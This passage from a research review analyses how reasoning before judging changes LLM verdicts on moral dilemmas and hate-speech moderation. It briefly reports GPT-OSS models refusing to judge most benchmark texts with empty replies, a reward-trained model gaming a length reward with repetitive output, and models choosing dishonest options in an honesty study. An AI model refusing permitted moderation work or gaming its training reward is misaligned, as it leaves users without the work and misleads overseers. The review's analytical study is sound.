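The 8.3% noise floor is a poor baseline for the 22.8% flip rate because they come from different sets of texts. The noise floor covers all 2,939 dilemmas, while the prompt experiment used a balanced sample of 100, in which GPT-4.1's first run had assigned each of the four fault labels to 25 texts. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts were "other person at fault", the most stable label. Edits to the story flipped 8.9% of those verdicts, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault", 50.6% for "everyone at fault" and 54.0% for "no one at fault".

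Balancing the sample therefore increased its share of unstable cases. The four flip rates average 35.8%. In the full set, the average would be between 18% and 29%, depending on how the remaining 44.4% of verdicts divide among the three less stable labels. On this estimate, balancing raises the flip rate by a factor of 1.2 to 2. If noise increases by the same factor, the noise floor for these 100 texts is about 10% to 16%. Adjusting for two runs instead of three lowers it to roughly 7% to 11%.

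Much of the 22.8% is therefore above the floor, though the gap varies by model. GPT-4.1's 21% is far above any plausible floor. Claude's 13% is less clearly above its own, since its adjusted floor could be as high as 8% and a rate measured on 100 texts has a margin of error of about 7 points.

These adjustments are rough, partly because the published rates for each label are inconsistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give 30.2% for "no one at fault", and if 55.6% of verdicts are in the most stable category, the four rates above cannot average to their overall rate of 12.4%. They could calculate the floor directly from the three verdict-first runs they already have of every unedited dilemma, including these 100.

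Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts in the balanced sample, but it would probably change about 12% to 18% on an ordinary mix of forum posts. The evidence also doesn't support van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that the form of the prompt matters more than any edit to the story. Retelling the story in the third person changed a larger share of verdicts than asking for the explanation first, even though the retelling was tested on the full set of dilemmas, where verdicts are more stable than in the balanced sample.

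### Reasoning models and re-checking

If reasoning leads a model to the considerations that matter, its verdicts should depend less on how the prompt is arranged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Each model judged 1,200 texts, most of them edited, under the verdict-first, explanation-first and system-message prompts.

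The reported overall flip rate is 19.4%, but the table of agreement between pairs of prompts implies about 22%. Both figures are close to the rates for ordinary models. The most informative comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, because the underlying model is the same. All three prompts produced the same verdict on 69.2% of texts with thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 and V3, which their developer trained from the same base, had rates of 61.3% and 58.6%. O3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

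Three of the reasoning models show the text they write before answering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark whether the reasoning model re-checked its conclusion in each trace, for instance by reconsidering a first impression or arguing the other person's side. The three prompts produced the same verdict 37.9% of the time when the model re-checked its conclusion under all three, and 76.2% of the time when it never did.

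It would be easy to conclude that second thoughts make a model unstable. But a hard dilemma can produce both results. If a model is close to evenly divided between two labels, its reasoning has more to say for each side, and a small change in the prompt is more likely to tip the verdict. Suppose that half of the dilemmas are hard and that re-checking has no effect at all:

| | Traces that re-check | Agreement across prompts |
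|---|---|---|
| Hard dilemmas | 90% | 35% |
| Easy dilemmas | 20% | 80% |

Agreement would then be 43% where the model re-checks and 75% where it does not, which would account for most of the observed gap even if re-checking had no effect. To separate the two explanations, one could compare dilemmas whose direct verdicts were equally uncertain, or run the same dilemma with and without an instruction to re-check.

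Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also think that the dilemma causes the re-checking. They point out that when one model re-checks a dilemma, the others do so 85.2% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on how common re-checking is, and they give two figures. If it appears in 45.8% of traces, as in the main results, the overlap strongly suggests that the models respond to the same dilemmas. If it appears in 85.6%, as in the appendix, re-checking at random would produce about the same overlap. Agreement between models is better evidence, as it was 24.6% on the dilemmas with the most re-checking and 81.7% on those with the least.

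The quality of the re-checking might matter too. It was annotated as strong, meaning it could plausibly have changed the conclusion, in 50.0% of Claude's traces but only 14.0% of QwQ-32B's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call QwQ-32B the least stable of the reasoning models, with a flip rate of 22.9%. But DeepSeek R1 is slightly less stable in the table of agreement across prompts, so the link between shallow re-checking and instability is weak.

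### Thinking mode on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models with thinking on and off, using the same prompt. The prompt asked for a verdict, a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence rating, the ethical framework applied and a few sentences of reasoning, in that order, so with thinking off the models gave their judgement before writing any reasoning. Each model answered 100 short scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

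The scenarios included trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, and questions about harm, loyalty or disgust. They also included paraphrased pairs, sets of three scenarios that varied the people involved, and ten policy dilemmas. The percentages in the table are the shares of scenarios on which the answer changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
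|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

The amount of added reasoning differed greatly between models. Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens, enough for a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what longer thinking would do. Gemini's thinking can't be turned off completely, so its figure compares minimal thinking with low thinking. But the amount of reasoning doesn't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts than Gemini with less than a sixth of the tokens.

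Some of these changes are noise. Within a single mode, the three runs gave differing verdicts on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Taking the majority verdict removes much of this variation, but not all. If a model gives one answer two-thirds of the time, the majorities from two sets of three runs will differ 38% of the time. Seven such scenarios would produce about three changed verdicts even if the mode stayed the same. The 1% rates are therefore indistinguishable from noise, but the 8% and 9% rates probably include a real effect.

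Each model chose its framework from six options, including utilitarian, which judges an act by its consequences, and deontological, which judges it by duties and rights. Every model changed its framework more often than its verdict, and Madur infers that thinking changes the stated rationale more often than the judgement. Part of the difference may arise because an answer with six possible values has more ways to change than one with two. Even repeated runs in the same mode disagreed about the framework on 4 to 22 scenarios. The experiment did not address whether the stated framework influenced the verdict.

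Without thinking, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed, which rose to 6.7 with thinking. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on these scenarios, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. A test on the individual scenarios gave p = 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons and acknowledges that the result would not be significant after correcting for them.

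There is also a selection effect. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without thinking, and a group selected for disagreement will tend to show less of it when measured again. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it fell on four, each with one model dissenting. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the unanimous ones lost 16, for a net gain of about 11 pairs out of roughly 1,000. This matches the nearly unchanged overall alpha (0.781 without thinking and 0.789 with it).

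Madur wrote the scenarios and did not have ethicists validate them. According to the paper, philosophers also disagree about the disputed ones, such as those on gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. None of those three is in the list of 21, which includes only one of the ten policy dilemmas but several classic disputes, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

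Thinking also appeared to make some models more consistent when the people in a scenario changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten sets without thinking and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one. These are changes of one or two sets per model, and not every inconsistency is a fault. In one set, DeepSeek-V3.1 excused a parent who stole food for children who had not eaten for two days, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. Those cases differ in more than social class, so a judge could reasonably treat them differently.

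### Why the flip rates differ

Much of the gap between 22.8% and Madur's 1% to 9% comes from how the two studies count flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five labels, so a change from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" counts as a flip even though the narrator is still blamed. Only about 52% of the flips between their structured prompts changed whether the narrator was blamed. With two labels, 22.8% would become roughly 12%. Correcting for the over-representation of fragile verdicts would lower that to between 6% and 10%, close to the upper end of Madur's results. That estimate would still include some noise, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared single runs, while Madur compared majorities of three.

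Whether reasoning changes a verdict also depends on the text. Forum posts are long, one-sided and full of detail that could count for or against the narrator. Textbook cases are short, and they and their usual answers are almost certainly in the models' training data, as Madur notes. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, described the basic trolley problem in full to four OpenAI models and asked whether to divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Both the reasoning models and the others said yes at least 94% of the time. When a model gives the same answer that consistently, reasoning is unlikely to change it.

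The footbridge version is less settled. o3-mini endorsed pushing the stranger in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while the two non-reasoning models never did. Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. It also depended on the wording. When the prompt named the problem without describing it and asked whether pushing was morally permissible, o3 answered yes in 9% of replies and the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini in 92%.

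Himmelreich also found that a noise floor can go out of date. GPT-4o answered yes to one trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, although the model version and prompt were the same and answers were stable within each session. If someone had collected direct verdicts on the first date and staged verdicts on the second, this drift would have looked like an effect of the stages.

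The two studies also got models to reason in different ways. An explanation-first prompt changes the instructions as well as the order of the output, and the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used for this comparison answered with a single visible paragraph. A thinking mode keeps the instructions the same and uses reasoning that the provider trained the model to do. The studies' results can't show how much the method matters, because the labels, texts and models also differed, with the models about a year apart. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, using the same texts, prompts and five labels, which could help show this. So far they have used those runs to compare how steady the verdicts are across prompts, not how often thinking changed them.

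Neither study scored the verdicts against a reference label, so the flips can't be sorted into fixes and breaks.

### Which way the verdicts move

Two other studies of 2026 compared the same models with and without reasoning and found that the verdicts shifted in a consistent direction. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models of 4 billion to 30 billion parameters to choose between an honest and a dishonest option when honesty had a downside. In one case, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. For the direct verdict, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer tokens "A" and "B" immediately after the question. For the staged verdict, they had the model reason first, in some runs for a set length of 1 to 64 sentences.

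The models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they gave a verdict directly. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. Reasoning also increased honesty in Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model with a thinking mode, but the length of the reasoning made almost no difference.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is the more stable state, and that writing any long passage, whatever it argues, gives the model more chances to settle into it. Dishonest answers were also much more likely than honest ones to flip when the researchers reworded the question, sampled another answer or added random noise to the model's internal activations. They also found that the request to reason could move a model towards honesty before it had written anything. The wording of the prompt would then be part of the effect, which is one reason to expect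 a reasoning prompt and a thinking mode to give different results.

The difference in flip rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 20% of the direct verdicts were dishonest. As with right and wrong verdicts, the rarer verdict has a higher flip rate even when equal numbers flip in each direction. But equal flips would leave the totals unchanged, so they can't explain the overall movement towards honesty after reasoning.

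Different models mostly changed their answers on different dilemmas. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of dilemmas on which reasoning changed both models' verdicts from dishonest to honest by the number on which it changed at least one. The average was 0.17. They conclude that the changes depend more on each model's peculiarities than on the dilemma. The dilemma probably has some influence, though, because only about 20% of direct verdicts were dishonest, and at that rate two models whose changes were unrelated would typically score no more than about 0.11.

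Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that reasoning can change a model's answer to one moral question but not to a closely related one. They described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. Seven of the models they tested could run with thinking on or off, and five of these held the patient with that history more responsible when thinking was on. The changes were largest on questions about the illness and the loss of the transplant. The average rating rose by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, but stayed the same or fell slightly for Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite.

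When the models had to say who should get the kidney, most chose to decide at random with or without thinking, and thinking if anything made this more common. They often reasoned that the patient was responsible but that equal treatment required setting this aside. Thinking substantially changed the ratings in most of the models but had little effect on the allocation, so an experiment that recorded only one of these measures would have missed the difference.

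In the earlier human study that supplied the scenarios, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Thinking brought most models' ratings of responsibility closer to the human ratings but left their kidney allocations at least as far from the human choice as before. Hosseini and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct, because there is no consensus that a patient's past behaviour should affect who receives treatment.

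## Reasoning before the verdict in content moderation

Datasets for content moderation usually come with labels, so when reasoning changes a verdict, researchers can count the change as a correction or a new error, at least by the annotators' standard. There is reason to expect corrections because many hateful posts imply their message without stating it, and a model that writes out what a post implies may detect a message it would miss if it gave its verdict directly.

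### What an implicitly hateful post leaves out

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, use the term "soft hate" for posts that sound reasonable but lead the reader to a hostile conclusion. They divide the argument behind such a post into steps, as in this example about an unnamed group:

| Step | Example | In the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Groups that increase crime harm the community. | Yes |
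| Claim about the group | This group increases crime in our town. | Yes |
| Premise | This group harms our community. | No |
| Maxim | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. | No |
| Conclusion | This group should be expelled. | No |

Most readers supply the last three steps without noticing. A judge that mainly reacts to abusive words finds none in the first two.

Other posts depend on background knowledge. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) discusses a joke in which the writer's "dark" humour "picks cotton". The joke comes from SBIC, a collection of online posts labelled for offensiveness. To see the offence, a reader has to connect "dark" with Black people and cotton picking with slavery. The annotators wrote down only the implied message, that Black people are slaves, and did not explain either connection.

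But a judge can also supply a premise that the writer never intended. One SoftHateBench text says that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and that schools and government bodies in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. It rewrites a violent threat against a woman in a headscarf, but nearly the same sentences could appear in a news report. Any test of reasoning therefore has to count harmless posts wrongly flagged as well as hateful posts missed.

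### Two early systems

Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain step by step whether training posts were offensive, then trained much smaller models on its explanations. They kept an explanation only if GPT-3.5 reached the correct label after writing it. Across five small models and two datasets, training on these explanations raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points over training on labels alone. Training on the human annotators' short notes helped less in every case.

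HARE's small models judge directly, writing the label first and the explanation afterwards. Their improvement comes from what they learned in training, so it isn't evidence for reasoning before judging.

Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 itself are more relevant, because they ran it with and without a chain of thought. They report accuracy and F1 for the "hateful" or "offensive" label, which together determine how many posts of each kind the model judged correctly. The table gives the rounded results per 1,000 posts for SBIC and for Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets.

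| | SBIC, direct | SBIC, chain of thought | Implicit Hate, direct | Implicit Hate, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or hateful posts caught | 447 | 501 | 253 | 266 |
| Harmless posts cleared | 354 | 234 | 483 | 473 |
| All correct verdicts | 801 | 735 | 736 | 740 |

With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 caught 54 more offensive posts on SBIC but wrongly flagged 120 more harmless ones. At least 17% of the verdicts must have flipped, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. On Implicit Hate, the verdicts shifted in the same direction, but so slightly that accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning made GPT-3.5 more likely to flag posts without making it clearly better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in the small models they had trained, which made some of their mistakes by reacting too strongly to potentially harmful terms.

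HateGuard, a system that Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gives the model more guidance. Its prompts turn a definition of hate speech into a fixed series of questions:

1. Does the post mention an identity group or an individual?
2. Does it contain derogatory language, beyond casual swearing?
3. Is that language directed at the group or person mentioned?
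4. Does it incite hate against them?
5. Given these answers, is the post hateful?

The third question prevents the common mistake of assuming that an insult is aimed at the group a post mentions. A post that praises the Chinese New Year celebrations and complains about a "stupid" camera mentions a group and contains an insult, but the insult is aimed at the camera.

Vishwamitra and colleagues collected tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and labelled 4,000 of them. They report that HateGuard outperformed leading detection models by between 10.59% and 88%. The system also adds new slurs and newly targeted groups to its prompts as a wave of hate develops. During the pandemic, for example, it added "maskhole" and "BoomerRemover". An older detector may not have been trained on these words, so the reported improvement reflects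 the updated vocabulary and the use of a large language model as well as the questions.

Both systems date from the first year that researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting on hate speech, and models have changed a great deal since. HateGuard's method of asking about each element of a definition remains more useful than its figures, because it keeps the reasoning tied to the written policy.

### What a correct premise is worth

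SoftHateBench tests the missing premise directly. Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write softer versions of 4,745 openly hateful posts, with the same hostile conclusion. The base version names the group and contains no open abuse. A harder version refers to the group in code, and the hardest also hides the hostility behind disclaimers such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs".

Twelve moderation systems flagged an average of 76.8% of the original posts but only 21.2% of the hardest versions. This drop is somewhat exaggerated because Su and colleagues kept an original post only if more than 7 of 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors are among the twelve tested.

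Su and colleagues then gave three small models some of the missing steps. Each model judged the post alone, the post with its unstated premise, and the post with both the premise and the maxim. All three flagged more posts as they received more steps. Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0% of the hardest versions when it saw the post alone, 92.4% with the premise, and 94.2% with both the premise and the maxim. They conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to fill in the missing steps.

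The size of that jump needs careful interpretation because the model did not find the premise itself. The benchmark was generated by starting with a known hostile conclusion, deriving the premise from it, and then writing the post. A premise such as "this group harms our community" is openly hostile, so a model could flag it without connecting it to the post.

Su and colleagues' check with human readers suggests this happened. Three annotators read 500 of the hardest posts, and a majority could infer a hostile position from the text of only 64%. When given the premise, Qwen3-4B flagged more than 92%. If the sample is representative, at least 28 of every 100 posts were flagged even though most annotators saw no clear hostility in them.

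The experiment also used only hateful posts, and a judge that flags everything would score 100% on those. Adding harmless posts would not fully solve the problem if the researchers derived their premises in the same way, because a premise like "this group helps our community" would also reveal the answer. In a fairer test, the model would write the premise itself from the post alone, then judge a mix of hateful and harmless posts.

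SoftHateBench offers only indirect evidence on how well a model would do this. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that often reasons before giving its label, flagged 10.7% of the hardest posts, while the three smaller models that answered directly flagged 23.0% to 42.0%. Su and colleagues infer that ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning isn't enough. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the others in many other ways, and it may have a higher threshold for flagging any post.

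A second comparison supports that possibility. Su and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of hateful and harmless posts. Their reported accuracy and macro-F1 are consistent with a mixture in which half the posts were harmless and half were the hardest versions of the hateful posts. If so, GPT-OSS wrongly flagged less than 1% of the harmless posts but caught only 11% of the hateful ones, and GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 5% and caught 50%. Nearly all of these models' errors would then be missed hateful posts, which finding the missing premise should reduce.

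### Thinking mode when a post breaks several rules

A platform usually needs to know which rules a post breaks as well as whether it breaks any. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, built a benchmark with two tasks of this kind. In the first, a model reads 1,400 texts and picks every applicable label from a list of 12, including insult, religion and drug abuse. Of the 980 texts that break a rule, 81% have at least two labels. In the second task, the model judges 2,000 texts under four sets of rules and must permit anything the rules don't forbid. The rules for an esports chat, for example, forbid insults about gender but allow other insults.

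Dong and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with thinking mode off and on.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1, off | DeepSeek-V3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1, several labels | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1, several labels | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Coverage | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Safety accuracy | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
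| Average F1, changing rules | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Seconds per text | 9.7 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 11.2 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so common violations count most. Coverage is the average share of a text's correct labels that the model found. Thinking lowered every score on the first task for both models, and DeepSeek took seven times as long.

The loss from thinking is greater for naming violations than for deciding whether there are any. Dong and colleagues define safety accuracy as the share of harmless texts that the model leaves unflagged. But the more precise figures elsewhere in their paper are multiples of 1/1,400, whereas shares of the 420 harmless texts would be multiples of 1/420. Safety accuracy therefore appears to be the share of all texts that the model correctly sorted into safe and unsafe. If so, thinking lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question by three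 or four points, while DeepSeek's coverage fell by 23 points.

Thinking may have led DeepSeek to focus on the main violation and leave out the rest. Given how many labels the texts have, a judge that named exactly one correct violation in every unsafe text would have a coverage of 0.57, not far below DeepSeek's 0.63. The number of labels the model gave in each mode would help to test this explanation, but Dong and colleagues don't report it. Asking about each violation separately might prevent such omissions.

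They suggest that the cause is "overthinking", in which long reasoning leads the model away from the literal instructions in a task that requires strict adherence to explicit rules. They didn't test this, and their second task offers little support for it. That task depends most on following the stated rules, because the rules often permit things that a model would normally flag. On that task, thinking raised DeepSeek's score by five points and lowered GLM's by two.

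The labels may also have contributed to DeepSeek's large drop. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled the texts, and people chose the label only when all three disagreed. If DeepSeek labelled the texts with thinking off, its direct verdicts had an advantage because they were partly being compared with themselves. GLM-4.5 did not label any texts, and its coverage fell by only 6 points, which is probably the better guide to the effect of thinking mode on this task.

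Dong and colleagues recommend turning thinking off for rule-based moderation. Their results support this for labelling several violations at once, at least with these two models. When the rules change, the better setting depends on the model, and adding worked examples to the prompt may help about as much as thinking does, with less computation. Two examples raised DeepSeek's score on the changing-rules task from 0.60 to 0.64, most of the gain that thinking brought.

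### Four subjective rubrics at Netflix

A platform's own guidelines can be vaguer than a list of forbidden acts. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, a separate team at Netflix and Duke University (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four yes-or-no judgements that Netflix uses in its recommendation service. Two are about sensitive content, one in users' queries and the other in generated replies. The other two are about whether a reply's text, or the title it recommends, answers the query well, which is a matter of quality rather than moderation.

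The team compared verdicts given directly with verdicts given after explicit reasoning. They tested an unnamed leading commercial model and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also ran an unnamed commercial reasoning model at low and high effort. The table shows macro-F1 against human labels, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Commercial model, direct → reasoning | Reasoning model, low → high effort | Mistral-7B, direct → reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, direct → reasoning |
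|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive queries | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.895 → 0.874 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Sensitive replies | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.564 → 0.580 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Quality of text | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.882 → 0.863 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Quality of title | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.503 → 0.502 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Many of these gaps are small. The team reports a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.01, so two five-run averages could differ by up to about 0.013 from run-to-run noise alone. The commercial model's drop from 0.901 to 0.887 is barely larger than that, and its changes on sensitive replies and title quality are smaller. The choice of test texts adds uncertainty, but the team doesn't estimate it or report how many texts it used. If it used 500, a drop of 0.014 would correspond to about seven verdicts.

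The results show little benefit from reasoning for the commercial models, and perhaps a slight harm. The small models show larger changes. Mistral improved on all four tasks, by as much as 0.091. Qwen improved by more than 0.05 on two tasks, lost 0.041 on sensitive replies and stayed about the same on title quality.

Dong and colleagues think that models trained heavily on mathematics apply rigid, proof-like reasoning to questions that don't suit it. Mistral is weaker at mathematics, so in their view it reasons more flexibly. Qwen's two clear gains don't fit this explanation well. A simpler explanation is that Mistral had the most room to improve, because its direct score was the lowest on every task. Comparing two small models can't settle the question, because they differ in many ways besides mathematical training.

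Reasoning first trailed direct answering by the most when the team used majority voting on sensitive replies, sampling eight answers for each text and taking the most common one. The commercial model scored 0.690 when it answered directly and 0.574 when it reasoned first. The team suggests that voting reinforces unhelpful reasoning. But voting raised the reasoning model's score from 0.564 to 0.615 at low effort and from 0.580 to 0.623 at high effort.

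The direct score's rise from 0.622 to 0.690 with voting is also surprising. The team used greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature 0, for single verdicts, so each one is the model's most likely answer. With two possible answers, a majority of repeated samples should nearly always be that same answer, so voting should have changed the score very little. Eight votes can tie, and settling ties in favour of the rarer label might have raised the score, but the team doesn't say how it settled them. Until someone explains the rise, the gap of 0.116 is weak evidence that reasoning itself does so much harm.

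### Training a judge to reason about a rubric

The Netflix team also trained the two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. This improved Mistral's scores on all four tasks, but Qwen's score on sensitive queries fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost exactly what it had scored before training when answering directly. Qwen's reasoning also became shorter, from about 300 tokens to about 170. The team calls this "reasoning collapse". If a quick guess earns the same reward as a considered answer, training does nothing to preserve the reasoning.

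Their remedy pays extra for length, but only when the verdict is correct. For a response of $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.0002\,L & \text{if the verdict is correct and } L < 1000,\\ 1 & \text{if it is correct and } L \ge 1000,\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

When the team rewarded length regardless of the verdict, Qwen produced repetitive nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit and its score fell to 0.210. With a length reward that depended on the verdict, it wrote about 980 tokens and scored 0.851 on sensitive queries, the best result for a small model on that task. Its score on title quality also rose from 0.539 to 0.572.

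These results suggest that training can make reasoning about a rubric more useful, but they don't include a final score for the version trained to answer without reasoning. The team says only that this version improved faster early in training. The 0.851 score therefore shows that one way of training a reasoning judge works better than another, but a judge that answers without reasoning might do as well with the same amount of training and use much less computation.

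The point of view adopted in the reasoning can matter too. On one of the two sensitivity tasks, the team had the commercial model reason and judge as each of 1,500 invented characters. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst character to 0.792 for the best. The team doesn't say which task it was, so it is unclear whether the best character improved on the ordinary direct verdict, which scored 0.901 on queries and 0.622 on replies. The best of 1,500 scores is also partly due to luck and would probably fall on new texts. Even so, the wide range shows that "reason first" is an incomplete instruction, since a model reasoning as a lenient viewer may reach a different verdict under the same policy than one reasoning as a strict enforcer.

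### Models trained to moderate by reasoning

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI has released, as a model fine-tuned for moderation that uses reasoning to make decisions. Results from general-purpose models may not carry over to it, because GMP's thinking modes had no special training for moderation, and the Netflix experiment suggests that training can change whether reasoning helps.

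General-purpose reasoning models can also fail to reach a verdict. Dong and colleagues excluded two of OpenAI's open models from the GMP results because they so often refused to judge the texts, usually by returning an empty reply. On the several-label task, GPT-OSS-120B gave no usable answer for 58% of texts and GPT-OSS-20B for 92%. The researchers attribute this to the models' safety training, so it isn't evidence against reasoning as such. But if a moderation system treats an empty reply as a sign that the post is safe, it will let through offensive content that the model refused to judge.

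### Longer reasoning as a sign of a hard case

Reasoning may be useful even when it doesn't improve the verdict, because its length might show which posts were difficult. The probability of the final label usually no longer shows this after a chain of thought. Many commercial services report the number of reasoning tokens even when they hide the text.

Davidson showed 1,854 people in the United States pairs of invented social media posts. Each person saw 15 pairs and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy based on X's. The posts varied in the slur they contained, the topic, the user's apparent race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. Six reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, then judged the same pairs.

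The experiment controlled difficulty in advance through the use of racist slurs in each pair of posts. The choice is easy when only one post contains a slur, but when both contain the same slur or neither contains any, the judge has to rely on other differences between the posts. People took 31% longer on these matched pairs. The models also wrote more reasoning tokens, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B.

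Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas left it unclear whether re-checking makes verdicts unstable or whether hard cases cause both the re-checking and the instability. Davidson's result suggests that hard cases are the cause, because the content of the posts was randomised and the matched pairs produced longer reasoning. Longer reasoning could still have an effect of its own.

Reasoning length is more useful to a platform for finding difficult types of post than for finding difficult individual posts. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation between human response time and reasoning length was between 0.85 and 0.93, but it was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions. Much of the difference is due to noise in the human times, which also depend on reading speed and attention. Even a predictor that captured the separate effect of every feature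 that the experiment varied would have reached a correlation of only about 0.26 with single response times.

Agreement with people may be a more useful measure for a moderator. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it agreed with the person who had judged the pair 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, agreement was only 51% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Davidson didn't run the models with reasoning turned off, so the study can't show whether reasoning moved them towards or away from human choices. Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean worse choices, because the task has no correct answer, only one person judged each pair, and two people might also disagree about the hardest ones.

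The written reasoning also changed with difficulty. Davidson and two other raters coded 200 of Gemini's summaries of its reasoning. Every summary mentioned the slurs when they differed. When the slurs matched, Gemini more often mentioned the topic (95% of cases, compared with 78%), replies and likes. In one summary, it treated a post with 26 likes and a supportive reply as more harmful than a post with two likes. A human reviewer might find such a summary useful, because a policy on hateful language may not cover popularity.

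A platform could use this result by letting the model decide cases where its reasoning is short and sending those with the longest reasoning to human reviewers. It would have to set the threshold separately for each model, since average reasoning length in Davidson's experiment ranged from about 300 tokens for o3 to 2,100 for Qwen 3.5 9B. It would also need to test the method on single posts, because moderators rarely choose between two. Soft hate is a particular risk because a model that fails to infer the missing premise may clear the post after very little reasoning, and no human would then review it.

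## Summarising or restating the text before judging it

When a model reasons before judging, the original text stays in the prompt, whereas a summary can replace it. One call writes a shorter or more neutral version of the text, and a second call judges either that version alone (a summary-only design) or both versions together (a summary-plus-text design).

### What each design removes and what it can recover

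When a model judges only a summary, the original's tone, slang and appeals for sympathy can affect the verdict only if the summariser passes them on. The model also lacks any facts the summariser left out. Giving it both the summary and the original text restores those facts, but also the tone, slang and appeals that the summary was meant to remove.

In the invoice text, the narrator promises Joanne to keep quiet about her mistake and then tells the manager who asks. These two summaries of it, and the verdicts, are invented:

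| Summary | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| An employee promised a colleague to keep quiet about her billing error, then told a manager who asked. She has stopped speaking to the employee. | Narrator at fault |
| A manager asked an employee why a client had paid too little, and the employee told him about a colleague's billing error. She has stopped speaking to the employee. | Other person at fault |

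The second summary leaves out the promise, so Joanne seems to be punishing someone for answering a manager honestly, and the blame moves to her. Checking each sentence against the original would not reveal the problem, because both summaries are accurate.

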